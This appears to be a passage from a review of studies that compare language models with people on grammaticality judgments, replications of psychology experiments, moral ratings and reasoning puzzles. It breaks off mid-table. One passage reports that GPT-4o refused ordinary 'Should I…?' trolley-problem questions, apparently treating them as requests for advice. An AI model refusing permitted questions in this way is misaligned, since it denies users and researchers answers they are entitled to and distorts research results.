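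In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) tested three OpenAI models on 80 English sentences, half of them ungrammatical. Ten sentences covered each of eight grammatical phenomena, such as the order of adjectives. The researchers asked each model "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each sentence. They also recruited 80 people, each of whom judged each of the ten sentences for one phenomenon ten times.

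| Model | Correct | Answered yes |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75% |

None of the models did better than chance (50%) on the ungrammatical sentences, whereas people did well on both grammatical and ungrammatical ones. The models also answered less consistently than people. On average, 1.84 of a model's ten answers to a sentence differed from its more common answer. People's accuracy improved as the sentences were repeated.

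Some of this instability comes from the default settings the researchers used. A temperature of zero would have removed most of it, but probably without making the answers more accurate. When Dentella and colleagues kept only each model's more common answer to each sentence, the share of yes answers rose from 74.7% to 85%. The comparison of learning is also uneven. People saw the same ten sentences repeatedly in one sitting, while the models received all 80 in one shuffled pool, and it is unclear from the method section whether earlier answers stayed in the context window.

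### The same sentences, measured by probability

In August 2024, *PNAS* published a critical letter, *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024). Its main objection was that the question tests more than grammar, because answering it also requires knowing what "grammatically correct" means. Hu and colleagues paired each of the 80 sentences with one that differed only in the grammatical feature at issue, which linguists call a minimal pair. They then checked which sentence in each pair had the higher probability under the model. This measure used whole sentences, whereas the false-belief study used the log-odds of two words.

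By this measure, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were right almost every time for seven of the eight phenomena. The exception was centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another, as in "The cup that the runner who the bank sponsored won was stolen". Leaving out "won" makes the sentence ungrammatical, but many readers don't notice. People scored only 47.1% on these sentences.

People also accepted a sentence more often when the models gave it a higher probability relative to its partner. The correlation between acceptance and relative surprisal, which is higher for less probable sentences, was −0.74 for one model and −0.67 for the other. Some human "errors" may be real differences in usage. For example, 43% of people accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had classed as ungrammatical.

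These results are less precise than "almost every time" suggests, because each phenomenon had only ten original sentences. Even a perfect score on ten pairs would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 70%.

In the original study, people pressed C for correct or N for not correct, while the models answered freely. Hu and colleagues also repeated the direct question, changing only the models' instruction to match the one people had received. The bias towards yes disappeared in text-davinci-003, which had shown it most strongly, but remained in text-davinci-002. Both models' accuracy was still near chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which were not in the original study, did better than the people.

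The two older models were therefore still inaccurate when asked directly with different wording, but their yes bias depended partly on how they had to reply. The newer models' success is harder to interpret because Dentella and colleagues had put their sentences online in October 2023, so those models may have seen them in training. Neither team mentions preregistration.

### One pair through both measures

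The sentences "I ate an apple" and "I eated an apple" show how the same model can pass one test and fail the other. All figures in this example are invented.

| Measure | Figures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the log probabilities of the two sentences | −18 for "ate", −27 for "eated" | Correct |
| Ask about each sentence and take the likelier answer | "Ate": yes 0.90, no 0.08. "Eated": yes 0.70, no 0.25 | One of two correct |
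| Ask about each sentence, but compare the answers across the pair | Right answers: 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.225. Wrong answers: 0.70 × 0.08 = 0.056 | Correct |

The model assigns the grammatical sentence about 8,000 times the probability of the ungrammatical one, yet it answers yes to both. Over ten runs, it would answer no to "I eated an apple" two or three times, which Dentella and colleagues would record as instability.

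The third row uses the same question as the second but leads to a different conclusion. The model is less inclined to say yes to the ungrammatical sentence than to the grammatical one, and comparing the two answers removes its general preference for yes. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from whether sentences are judged singly or in pairs, however the researcher questions the model.

### The reply: people don't need pairs

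Dentella's group made this point in *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024). People can judge a sentence on its own, so if probability reflects grammar, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best threshold the group found in Hu and colleagues' data classified only 60% of sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, almost the same as the original results from direct questions.

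They also objected that fewer than half of the sentences in the new analysis came from their study, and that it compared people's judgments with models' probabilities, which are different kinds of data. They thought the scoring was too generous in places, since the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" counted as an answer of C. Such replies are not humanlike, but a few of them would not explain why GPT-4 did better than people.

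The threshold argument has a more basic difficulty, which Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, set out formally. They treat the probability of a sentence as depending on what it expresses (its message) and whether it contains a grammatical error. Under some simplifying assumptions:

log P(grammatical sentence) ≈ log P(message)

log P(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ log P(message) + log P(error) + constant

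If both sentences express the same message, subtracting one line from the other removes the message and leaves only the effect of the error. If the messages differ, an unusual message can lower the log probability more than an error does. "Ottoline peeled a quince" might have a log probability of −35, which is lower than the −27 for "I eated an apple", so no threshold could accept the first and reject the second.

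Changing even one word can change what a sentence means. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually write about a single moon.

In tests on several English collections, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B chose the grammatical sentence in about 80% of pairs. When the researchers mixed all the sentences together, no score based on probability separated the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones well. The best score had an area under the curve of no more than 0.75, meaning that a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most three times in four. The theory predicts this poor separation even for a model that has learned the grammar, so the result can't show that a model hasn't learned it.

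### A fairer test, or a different question

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against overlooking side demands of a task that make a model fail at something it can do. On this view, the probability measure is fairer because it does not require the model to understand a question about grammar. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) likewise concludes that the original negative results must be strongly qualified, although it relies mainly on the same minimal-pair findings.

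Dentella and colleagues had anticipated this defence and considered it unfalsifiable, since one could dismiss any test that a model fails as unsuitable. But the defence can be tested, because if answering the question is a separate skill, the gap between the two measures should shrink as models become more capable. Studies of small models, beginning with *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023), found that direct questions gave much worse results than probabilities. Later work found a smaller gap in larger models.

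The probability measure also has a weakness, which is that success on ordinary pairs doesn't show whether a model has learned a general rule about verbs. The model may assign a higher probability to "ate" than to "eated" only because "ate" appeared far more often in its training data.

The minimal pairs are good evidence that text-davinci-003 had learned many of the distinctions in English grammar. They don't show that it could judge a sentence as people do, and it did badly at this under both sets of instructions. The direct question is the relevant test for someone who wants to use a model to check grammar.

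Newer work suggests models hold more information about single sentences than their probabilities show. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise grammatical sentences. The probe did better than probability on both pairs and single sentences, and a probe trained on English also worked in other languages. This partly meets the demand for a test without pairs, but a probe can pick up information that the model does not use when it answers a question.

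### When the company hides the probabilities

By 2024, OpenAI had stopped returning these probabilities for most of its models. Hu and colleagues report probability results only for the two older models, and they tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 only with direct questions. They didn't measure probabilities for any model that passed the direct test, so their letter can't show how the two measures compare in such a model.

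Researchers can recover some of the missing information through repeated runs, such as by asking a model the same question several hundred times to estimate how often it says yes. They can't estimate the probability of a whole sentence this way, because a model would write a sentence with a log probability of −18 only about once in 66 million attempts. They also can't use probes, which require access to the model's internal activity. Researchers can therefore ask a closed model for judgments but can't check them against the other measures, and a wrong answer might reflect either weak grammar or trouble with the question.

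### Both measures on models from 2025 and 2026

*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) compared the two measures on 17 open-weight models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. The test used 282 pairs of replies that differed in which word was emphasized. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", for example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. The emphasis was shown in eight ways, including capitals and bold type.

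Pasternak tested each model in three ways. The first test compared the probabilities of the two sentences. In the second, the model chose the better of the two sentences, then chose again with the order reversed to cancel any preference for the first option. In the third, the model judged each sentence separately with a yes or no, and the answers were scored across the pair, as in the third row of the invented example.

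All 17 models scored above chance when measured by their probabilities. The small models scored lower when asked directly, while some larger ones scored higher. Gemma 4 31B had the best score, 95.3%, when choosing between two sentences, well above its result from probabilities. Models generally scored lower on yes-or-no questions than when choosing between two sentences, although better prompts might have helped.

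Pasternak suggests that models rarely add emphasis unprompted, so the probabilities they assign to such sentences are a noisy measure, a problem that doesn't arise when a model only has to read the emphasis. To test this, Pasternak replaced the usual emphasis marks with random strings of symbols, which a model would be even less likely to write. Accuracy fell more for probabilities than for choices between sentences. Choosing did significantly better in twelve of the 34 combinations of model and prompt, up from five with the usual marks.

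So the direct question, which was the harsher test for the models of 2022, is not always harsher. Pasternak compares probabilities to producing language and judgments to understanding it, and argues that a full assessment needs both. The study covers one feature of English and mentions no preregistration. It also tested no people, so the 95.3% has no human baseline.

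## Simulated participants: published experiments and moral ratings

In the studies described so far, researchers compared models with people to learn about the models. Other researchers want to use models in place of people. They prompt a model to answer as a study participant would, and treat its answers as a prediction of the human ones. A simulated participant costs very little and doesn't get tired, so even a moderately accurate one could be useful. Here it matters less whether the model reasons as people do than whether its answers lead to the same conclusions.

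### How a model stands in for a participant

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual prompt as having three parts, in this order: a description of the person or group to simulate, such as American women over 40; a scenario or other stimulus; and the questionnaire. The researcher collects many replies, either by changing the description or by repeating one prompt at a temperature above zero, and analyses them as if they came from a sample of people. In an experiment, half of the runs get one version of the scenario and half get another.

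Simulated results can match human results in direction, size or spread. Suppose a warning lowers people's trust in a company by 0.5 points on average, and their answers have a standard deviation of 2. Cohen's d, which divides the effect by the standard deviation, is then 0.25. A model might lower its rating by 0.25 points, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 between runs. The direction is right, but the effect is half as large in points and the spread is a twentieth as large, so the model's d is 2.5, ten times the human figure. A model that gives very uniform answers can therefore appear to exaggerate an effect that it understates.

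A single replication score hides these differences. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a study of classic effects such as conformity to a group, the researchers planned to combine direction and size into one score, allowing a fixed margin of error. They dropped the score after seeing the results for five effects, because any margin wide enough to be fair to all five was too wide to tell them apart. They now report direction and size separately, and they released the original plan, finalized before data collection, with the abandoned score included.

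### Many Labs 2 with a model

Psychologists in the Many Labs 2 project repeated 28 published studies, usually with several thousand people in each. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) gave 14 of these studies to text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model from the analogy and false-belief disputes. They left out the other 14, which a text-only model could not do, for instance because they used pictures or compared countries. They preregistered the work and ran each of the 14 they used about 1,000 times at the default temperature of 1.

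Only eight of the 14 studies could be analysed. The model reproduced three of the eight original results (37.5%) and three of the eight Many Labs 2 results, though not the same three. The human participants in Many Labs 2 had reproduced four of the eight original results. The table gives Cohen's d for the six studies that used it.

| Finding | Original study | Many Labs 2 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
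| An expensive scarf seems a more generous gift than a cheap coat | 0.69 | 0.78 | 9.25 |
| People overestimate how many others would choose as they do (traffic ticket) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.27 |
| An unusual parent is more often both chosen and rejected for custody | 0.35 | −0.13 | 2.11 |
| Unprepared students expect the teacher to call on them | 0.39 | 0.18 | −2.49 |
| Calling people "consumers" lowers trust | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
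| Reading about orderly events encourages people to pursue goals | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.06 |

The count of three matches with Many Labs 2 depends heavily on significance tests. For the word "consumers", the model's effect was almost the same as that of the Many Labs 2 participants. But the model had fewer runs than Many Labs 2 had participants, and its confidence interval just included zero, so the result counts as a failure. The scarf result counts as a success, although the model's effect size (d) was twelve times that of the human participants. The study of orderly events counts as a match because neither the model nor the Many Labs 2 participants showed a significant effect.

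The other six studies failed because nearly every run gave the same answer to a central question, which left no variation for the planned test. Park and colleagues had not foreseen this. They call it the "correct answer" effect, although the questions had no correct answer, and define it as agreement among at least 99% of runs. The model chose a kiss from a favourite film star over $50 in all 520 runs, compared with 51% of the people in Many Labs 2. In all 1,030 runs of another study, it answered that pushing a large man in front of a trolley to save five people was impermissible, compared with 83% of people.

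Some of the uniform answers depended on the order of the options. The model chose "strongly conservative" as its political orientation in 99.6% of runs. When Park and colleagues reversed the list, it chose "strongly liberal" in 99.3% of runs. Both answers were the last option on their list. Reversing another list changed its answer about a company chairman from "a lot of praise" to "no praise". Six of the nine uniform answers that they tested this way stayed the same. In the trolley case, the model still answered that the push was impermissible in all 982 runs after they added a random description of a person. These follow-ups were exploratory.

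Even when a model gives the same answer to a scenario in every run, its answers can still differ between scenarios in the same direction as people's. The model called it permissible to divert the trolley in 36% of runs and to push the man in none, and people also object more to pushing. The planned statistic could not be computed because the model's answers about pushing did not vary.

The problem persisted after OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) reran Many Labs studies on GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen at several temperatures, and again could not calculate some effects because the answers were too uniform. We would expect this uniformity if the runs are repeated measurements of one respondent.

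### About 150 published experiments

The largest test of this kind has appeared in several versions whose figures are easy to confuse. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) used only GPT-4 in the September 2024 version of *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* For the 2025 article in *Nature Computational Science*, which has a different title, they used three models and slightly more experiments. All the experiments were scenario-based, meaning participants read about an invented situation and said how they would respond.

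| | Preprint, September 2024 | Journal article, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 154 | 156 |
| Models | GPT-4 | GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 |
| Main effects recovered | 76.0% of 618 | 73–81% of nearly 700 |
| Interactions recovered | 47.0% of 138 | 46–63% of over 160 |
| Significant where the original was not | 71.6% | 68–83% |

Each range in the last column runs from the lowest result among the three models to the highest. Later papers sometimes report these ranges as GPT-4's own results. A main effect is a difference between conditions, and an interaction occurs when one factor changes the effect of another. To count as recovered, an effect had to be significant and in the original direction.

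Effect sizes matched far less well. Only 19.44% of GPT-4's confidence intervals contained the original effect, and most of its effects exceeded the upper end of the original interval. Li gave a likely reason in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*. People are distracted and differ from one another, whereas repeated calls to a model come from essentially the same source, so the differences within each group are small. This alone can multiply d, as the trust example shows.

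Small spread in GPT-4's answers also makes almost any difference significant. This may explain the most worrying figure in the table: GPT-4 produced a significant result in 71.6% of cases where the original experiment had found no effect. That is close to the 76.0% of cases in which it reproduced an effect the original had found, so a significant result from GPT-4 is weak evidence that people show the effect. Some of the original null results may have missed real effects, but it is unlikely that seven in ten did.

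The 76% also needs care because it measures agreement with published results. Only about half of published psychology findings recur when researchers repeat the studies with new people, so a perfect simulation of people should fail to recover many of them. That rate may not apply to the experiments Cui and colleagues chose, which differ from those in the human replication projects, and scenario studies may be more reliable than average. A high rate could also mean that a model recognises what a published study was supposed to show, as GPT-4o may have done with cognitive dissonance.

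GPT-4 sometimes misunderstood the materials or gave identical answers in every run, so the team adapted the materials, added explanations and set constraints to make the sample more varied, according to Tsinghua University. Psychologists also revise confusing instructions for people, but each adjustment can make success more likely, especially when the researchers already know the original result. Recovery rates fell sharply for experiments about race and gender, where the models tended to give the ethically safe answer even when told to ignore social norms.

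A similar project on media research got comparable figures. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) recovered 84 of 111 main effects (76%), but only 27% of interactions. It attributes the gap to interactions needing larger samples to detect, being more sensitive to context, and replicating poorly in people too. If many published interactions are false, a model that fails to recover them may be closer to the truth than the original papers were, but only new human data could settle this.

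### Moral ratings and small edits

In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's moral ratings with people's ratings from earlier studies. Across 464 scenarios, ranging from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone, the correlation was .95. Many researchers took this as a sign that models might replace participants in at least some kinds of study.

Schröder and colleagues objected that the scenarios came from published work, so the same or similar text was probably in the training data. They argued that a language model generalises to text that looks similar, whether or not it means the same. They therefore edited 30 of the scenarios to change the meaning while keeping most of the words. If the model simulates human judgment, its ratings should change as people's do after the edit.

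Of 400 people recruited online, 374 passed an attention check. Each rated either the original or the edited scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, and ran each query ten times. Other researchers had made Centaur by further training that Llama model on about ten million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. The table shows the average ratings for four of the scenarios.

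| Scenario (edit in brackets) | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigned to release wrongfully (rightfully) convicted prisoners | 2.60 (−1.35) | 3.86 (3.81) |
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame (shave) him | −2.94 (0.48) | −3.90 (−3.82) |
| Set traps to kill stray cats (rats) | −2.78 (1.24) | −3.96 (−1.59) |
| Closed the elevator before an elderly neighbor (mosquito) could get in | −2.36 (1.22) | −3.47 (−3.28) |

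The models' ratings correlated with people's at .97 to .99 on the original wording, so the earlier finding replicated, but the correlations fell to between .46 and .64 on the edited wording. The edit changed people's average rating of a scenario by 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur.

A model might have treated some edits as typing errors and answered a more plausible question, much as ChatGPT corrected implausible sentences in the psycholinguistic experiments. This is a weaker excuse here because the instructions stated that some behaviours would seem bizarre but were not mistakes. Whatever the cause, a researcher who used GPT-4o-mini in place of people would have concluded that the public strongly approves of freeing the guilty.

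The title of the August 2025 preprint denies that language models simulate human psychology at all, and Schröder and colleagues advise psychologists not to use them as participants. They also argue that different models respond very differently to new items, and the data support this narrower claim better than they support the title. Llama and Centaur changed their ratings about three times as much as GPT-4o-mini did. For these two models, the relation between the original and edited ratings did not differ significantly from the human one after correction for multiple tests, although a regression showed that they responded to the edits differently from people. A test of four models on thirty scenarios can refute the claim that any model can replace people in any study, but it can't show that no model will replace them in a particular study.

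### How a correlation can be near 1 and the ratings wrong

The original scenarios made a correlation of .99 easy to achieve, even without near-perfect agreement. People's average ratings were all either below −1.9 or at least 2.4, so a program that could output only "good" or "bad" would also correlate with them at about .99.

Correlation also ignores errors in level and scale. It is the covariance of two sets of ratings divided by the product of their standard deviations. Subtracting each set's average removes errors in level, and dividing by its standard deviation removes errors in scale. Four invented ratings illustrate this.

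| Scenario | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing from a friend | −3 | −2 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Breaking a small promise | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Holding a door open | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Pulling a stranger from a river | 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Correlation with people | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Average error in points | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Concordance with people | – | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

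Model A rates everything one point too high and so finds nothing wrong with breaking a promise. Model B halves every rating. Both have a perfect correlation. Model C is closer to people on average than either of them but has the lowest correlation. The last row uses a statistic designed to measure agreement, the concordance correlation coefficient:

Concordance = 2 × covariance / (variance of people + variance of model + squared difference between the averages)

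It reaches 1 only if the ratings are identical, and it ranks Model C first.

Which error matters depends on the study. If a researcher compares two versions of a scenario, Model A's extra point appears in both and cancels, so the estimated effect is right, while Model B's estimate would be half the true size in points. If the researcher wants to know whether people consider an act acceptable, Model A's ratings could lead to the wrong conclusion.

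Errors of this kind occur in real comparisons. On Schröder and colleagues' original scenarios, GPT-4o-mini's ratings were on average about 0.9 points further from zero than people's, despite the correlation of .99. Grizzard and colleagues had also reported in 2025 that models gave more extreme moral ratings than people did.

The gaps can also depend on the topic. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), models ranked kinds of wrongdoing roughly as people had. But on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. These errors would not cancel in a study that compared disloyalty with cruelty, so the researcher would get the size of the difference wrong, for example by overestimating it, and could not tell this from the good overall ranking.

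### The reply: confusing scenarios and better questions

In June 2026, members of the original team replied to their critics in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They argued that some of Schröder and colleagues' edits made no sense to people either, such as one in which a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten. They asked people to rate how confusing each scenario was, and the edited scenarios averaged 2.70 while the originals averaged 1.45. People also disagreed more about how to judge the edited scenarios.

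They then wrote 72 edited versions, which changed features such as whether the person meant to cause harm, and collected ratings from 727 people chosen to resemble the US population. On these new scenarios, the correlations between four models' ratings and people's ratings ranged from .89 to .95. Across the 72 originals and 72 edits combined, the correlation for GPT-5 was .97.

This shows that models do not always fail when the meaning of an item changes. Both studies tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which did much better on the second set of edits. The outcome therefore depends on the items, and each team wrote its own. The two sets also test different things. Schröder and colleagues deliberately kept the text almost unchanged to test whether models respond to wording or to meaning. Edits that change more of the wording are a weaker test of this.

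Confusion explains only part of the first result. The models' average error on Schröder and colleagues' scenarios was 1.08 points higher after the edit. Adjusting for how confusing people found the scenarios reduced this increase to 0.63, which was still significant. Adjusting also for how much people disagreed reduced it to 0.44, which was not significant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with both no remaining gap and one as large as the original. People may also disagree about a scenario because it is morally difficult, and Dillion and colleagues accept that the adjustment can't separate moral difficulty from confusion. GPT-4o-mini missed the human average by more than five points on the edit about rightfully convicted prisoners, even though that edit is clear.

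Their own figures show again why correlation isn't enough. GPT-5 had the highest correlation of the four models, but the smaller open-weight Qwen3-32B had the lowest mean squared error, 0.57 against GPT-5's 1.00. GPT-5 therefore typically missed by about one point on the nine-point scale, while the averages of two random halves of the human sample differed by only 0.23 points.

Neither team mentions preregistration for its test of the edited scenarios.

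The reply is more convincing about the spread of answers. Dillion and colleagues compared the usual method, which repeats a question 500 times and treats the answers as a sample, with asking the model directly how people would answer. In one version, the model estimated the share of people who would choose each point on the scale. In another, it estimated the average and standard deviation, from which the researchers built a distribution. For the GPT models, direct questions generally captured human disagreement much better than repetition did. The best form of question varied by model. GPT-5 estimated shares well, but Qwen gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios.

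A model can hold some information about how much people disagree even when its own answers hardly vary. To get this information, the researcher must ask the model to predict how people's answers are distributed, rather than to answer as a participant. The predicted distribution contains no individual answers, so it can't show, for example, whether the people who condemn one act also condemn another.

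The wording of the question can also change the result. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, was more willing than GPT-4o to sacrifice one person to save five. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the study with four then-current OpenAI models and varied the prompt. The result for the standard trolley problem did not replicate. GPT-4o had often declined to answer "Should I…?", apparently because its safety training led it to treat the question as a request for advice, and these refusals had made it look opposed to the sacrifice. When asked whether the act was morally permissible, it favoured saving the five in 99% of its answers. A simulation of human participants would have the same error, since few people refuse to answer for fear of giving bad advice.

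### Forecasts and pilot studies

The best evidence for simulation comes from studies that use a model to predict which treatments will work. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (*Nature*), Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They asked GPT-4 to respond as various Americans would in each condition, and used the difference between conditions in average answers as the predicted effect. An earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, had slightly different totals and reported a correlation of .85 between predicted and actual effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

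These data avoid two weaknesses of the earlier replications. The original experiments were preregistered and large, so their results are a better benchmark than typical published findings. Many also appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, which makes it harder to attribute the model's accuracy to memorized results.

Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. This is compatible with the high correlation, because doubling every prediction leaves a correlation unchanged. He also reports that combining model and human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, and that accuracy was somewhat higher for white and Republican respondents than for others.

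A researcher with ten versions of a vaccination message and money to test only two can use such a ranking to choose them. Even critics of simulation tend to accept its use for piloting. Schröder and colleagues suggest using models to pilot studies and refine materials, provided that people supply the main data. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-5's guesses about which scenarios would confuse people correlated at .81 with people's own ratings, so a model could find badly worded items before anyone pays for participants.

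Using a model to choose the sample size is riskier. Stanford HAI's *Social science moves in silico* lists this among the uses researchers hope for. Suppose a model predicts a d of 0.4 and the true value is 0.2. A study needs about 100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4, but nearly 400 per group for an effect of 0.2. With 100 per group, the researcher would have about a 29% chance of detecting the real effect and would probably conclude that the treatment doesn't work.

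Researchers cannot use the model's stated confidence to predict where its ratings will be wrong. In Dillion and colleagues' data, GPT-5 was less confident about scenarios on which people disagreed, but its confidence had almost no relation to how far its own rating was from the human average (r = −.02). GPT-4o-mini was slightly more confident when its rating was further from that average.

Further training may reduce some of these errors. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments. On studies it had not seen, their best model produced answers 36% closer to the human distributions. But Centaur, which had similar training, did no better than plain Llama on the edited moral scenarios, so a gain on new studies that resemble the old ones may not extend to unusual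 materials.

The main practical difficulty is knowing when to trust a simulation without running the human study. Researchers often check a model against people in one setting and then use it in a related one. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls this heuristic, since it assumes that the model's accuracy carries over. The moral ratings show how that assumption can fail. A researcher who had checked GPT-4o-mini on the 30 originals would have had good reason to trust it on the edits, where its accuracy did not carry over. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, a 2026 preprint, also judges it unreliable to replace participants with a model, and focuses on combining the model's predictions with answers from real participants.

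### A newer model and the size of effects

Models have improved since GPT-4, and at least one newer model comes close to reproducing the size as well as the direction of human effects. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. About half saw a label with an AI system's assessment of each headline. For every human rating, they gave each model a description of the person, including political affiliation, along with the same headline and any label, and asked for one number. They then applied the same statistical tests to the human and model ratings.

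| | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra accuracy given to headlines from one's own side, in points | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Effect of seeing labels, as a share of variance (partial η²) | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 16.8% |
| Correlation with people's changes in rating | – | .86 | .85 | .72 |

The labels had a significant effect in people and in all three models, so a count of replicated effects would record a success for each model on that test. But the label accounted for over fifty times as much of the variance in Llama's ratings as in people's. The last row compares how much the labels changed people's and models' ratings in 63 combinations of headline, political group and label. GPT-5.2 and Gemma have nearly the same correlation with people, but GPT-5.2's changes were about the same size as people's, while Gemma's were much smaller.

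GPT-5.2 did better than I would expect from earlier studies, which found inflated effects. But this is one experiment with one prompt template, and the human effect was so small that a result close to it is partly just a result close to zero. The two weaker models are small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so the comparison provides little evidence about how other large models would do. Hoq and Weninger conclude that researchers can't treat the models' answers as interchangeable with people's and must check each hypothesis separately.

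### Digital twins of individuals

All the results so far concern groups. A digital twin simulates one particular person using information about them. It has to meet a stricter standard than a simulated group, because errors about individuals can cancel out in an average.

A few demographic facts are not enough for a model to simulate a particular person accurately. Dillion and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B the sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and urban or rural home of 16,000 real people in 32 countries, and asked it to answer 36 questions about family values as each person would. Across 547,419 answers, the model's responses correlated with the people's own at .28. The same model's direct estimates of the average answer in each country correlated with the true averages at .50, and GPT-4.1's at .60. When the simulated individuals' answers were combined into national distributions,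 they were more accurate than repeated sampling but less accurate than estimates from the best direct questions about the distribution.

Even the .28 may overstate how well the model captured differences between individuals. Some statements are more popular than others almost everywhere, so a model that ignored the profiles and gave everyone the same answers would still correlate positively with people's responses if it rated the popular statements higher. To measure the value of a profile, a researcher could give the model another person's profile and see how far the correlation fell.

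*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) built simulations from people's detailed accounts of themselves and found that this detail made them more accurate and less distorted. The researchers also ran five published experiments on both the simulations and the people they were based on. When the simulations failed to reproduce a published effect, the researchers could check whether the people had also failed to show it. Cui and colleagues could not check this because they compared their models only with the published results.

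The test with five experiments concerns average effects, so it can't confirm that each twin behaves like the person it simulates. The researchers also correlated the sizes of the simulated and real effects. With only five pairs, even a correlation of .85 would not be statistically significant, and a correlation can't show whether every simulated effect is twice as large as the real one.

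## Reasoning errors and prompting techniques that changed with the model

Psychologists use the Cognitive Reflection Test to study hasty reasoning. In one of its problems, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

In early studies, OpenAI's GPT-3 models usually gave the tempting answer to problems like this. By mid-2023, GPT-4 almost never did. Both findings can be correct because they describe different models.

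### GPT-3 and the original problems

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave the largest GPT-3 model of the time 12 problems, many of them from famous experiments. Three were the original items of the Cognitive Reflection Test: the bat and ball, a problem about machines that make widgets, and one about lily pads that double in area every day. GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer to all three. It got six of the 12 problems right, and its six errors were ones people commonly make.

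Binz and Schulz did not conclude that GPT-3 could pass for a person, because it had probably seen these famous problems or similar ones in training, and small changes led to errors that people would not make. When the researchers changed one problem to say that the bat cost $1.00 more than "the bat" instead of "the ball", GPT-3 still answered that the ball cost 10 cents. In another problem, the solver chooses which cards to turn over to test a rule. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7 when the cards were listed as A, K, 4 and 7, but chose A and K when the list began with the numbers. The study does not mention preregistration, and three reflection items are too few to estimate an error rate.

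### Two hundred new problems

*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) tested ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, on 50 new versions of each of the three problems, at temperature zero. In one version, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. The tempting answer for the price of the rice cooker is $160, but the correct answer is $80.

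They also recruited 500 people online in June 2023 and excluded 45 who said they had used a language model or another outside source. Each person answered one problem of each type. The table gives the percentage of each kind of answer for people and four of the models.

| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 55 | 7 |
| GPT-3-curie | 15 | 21 | 64 |
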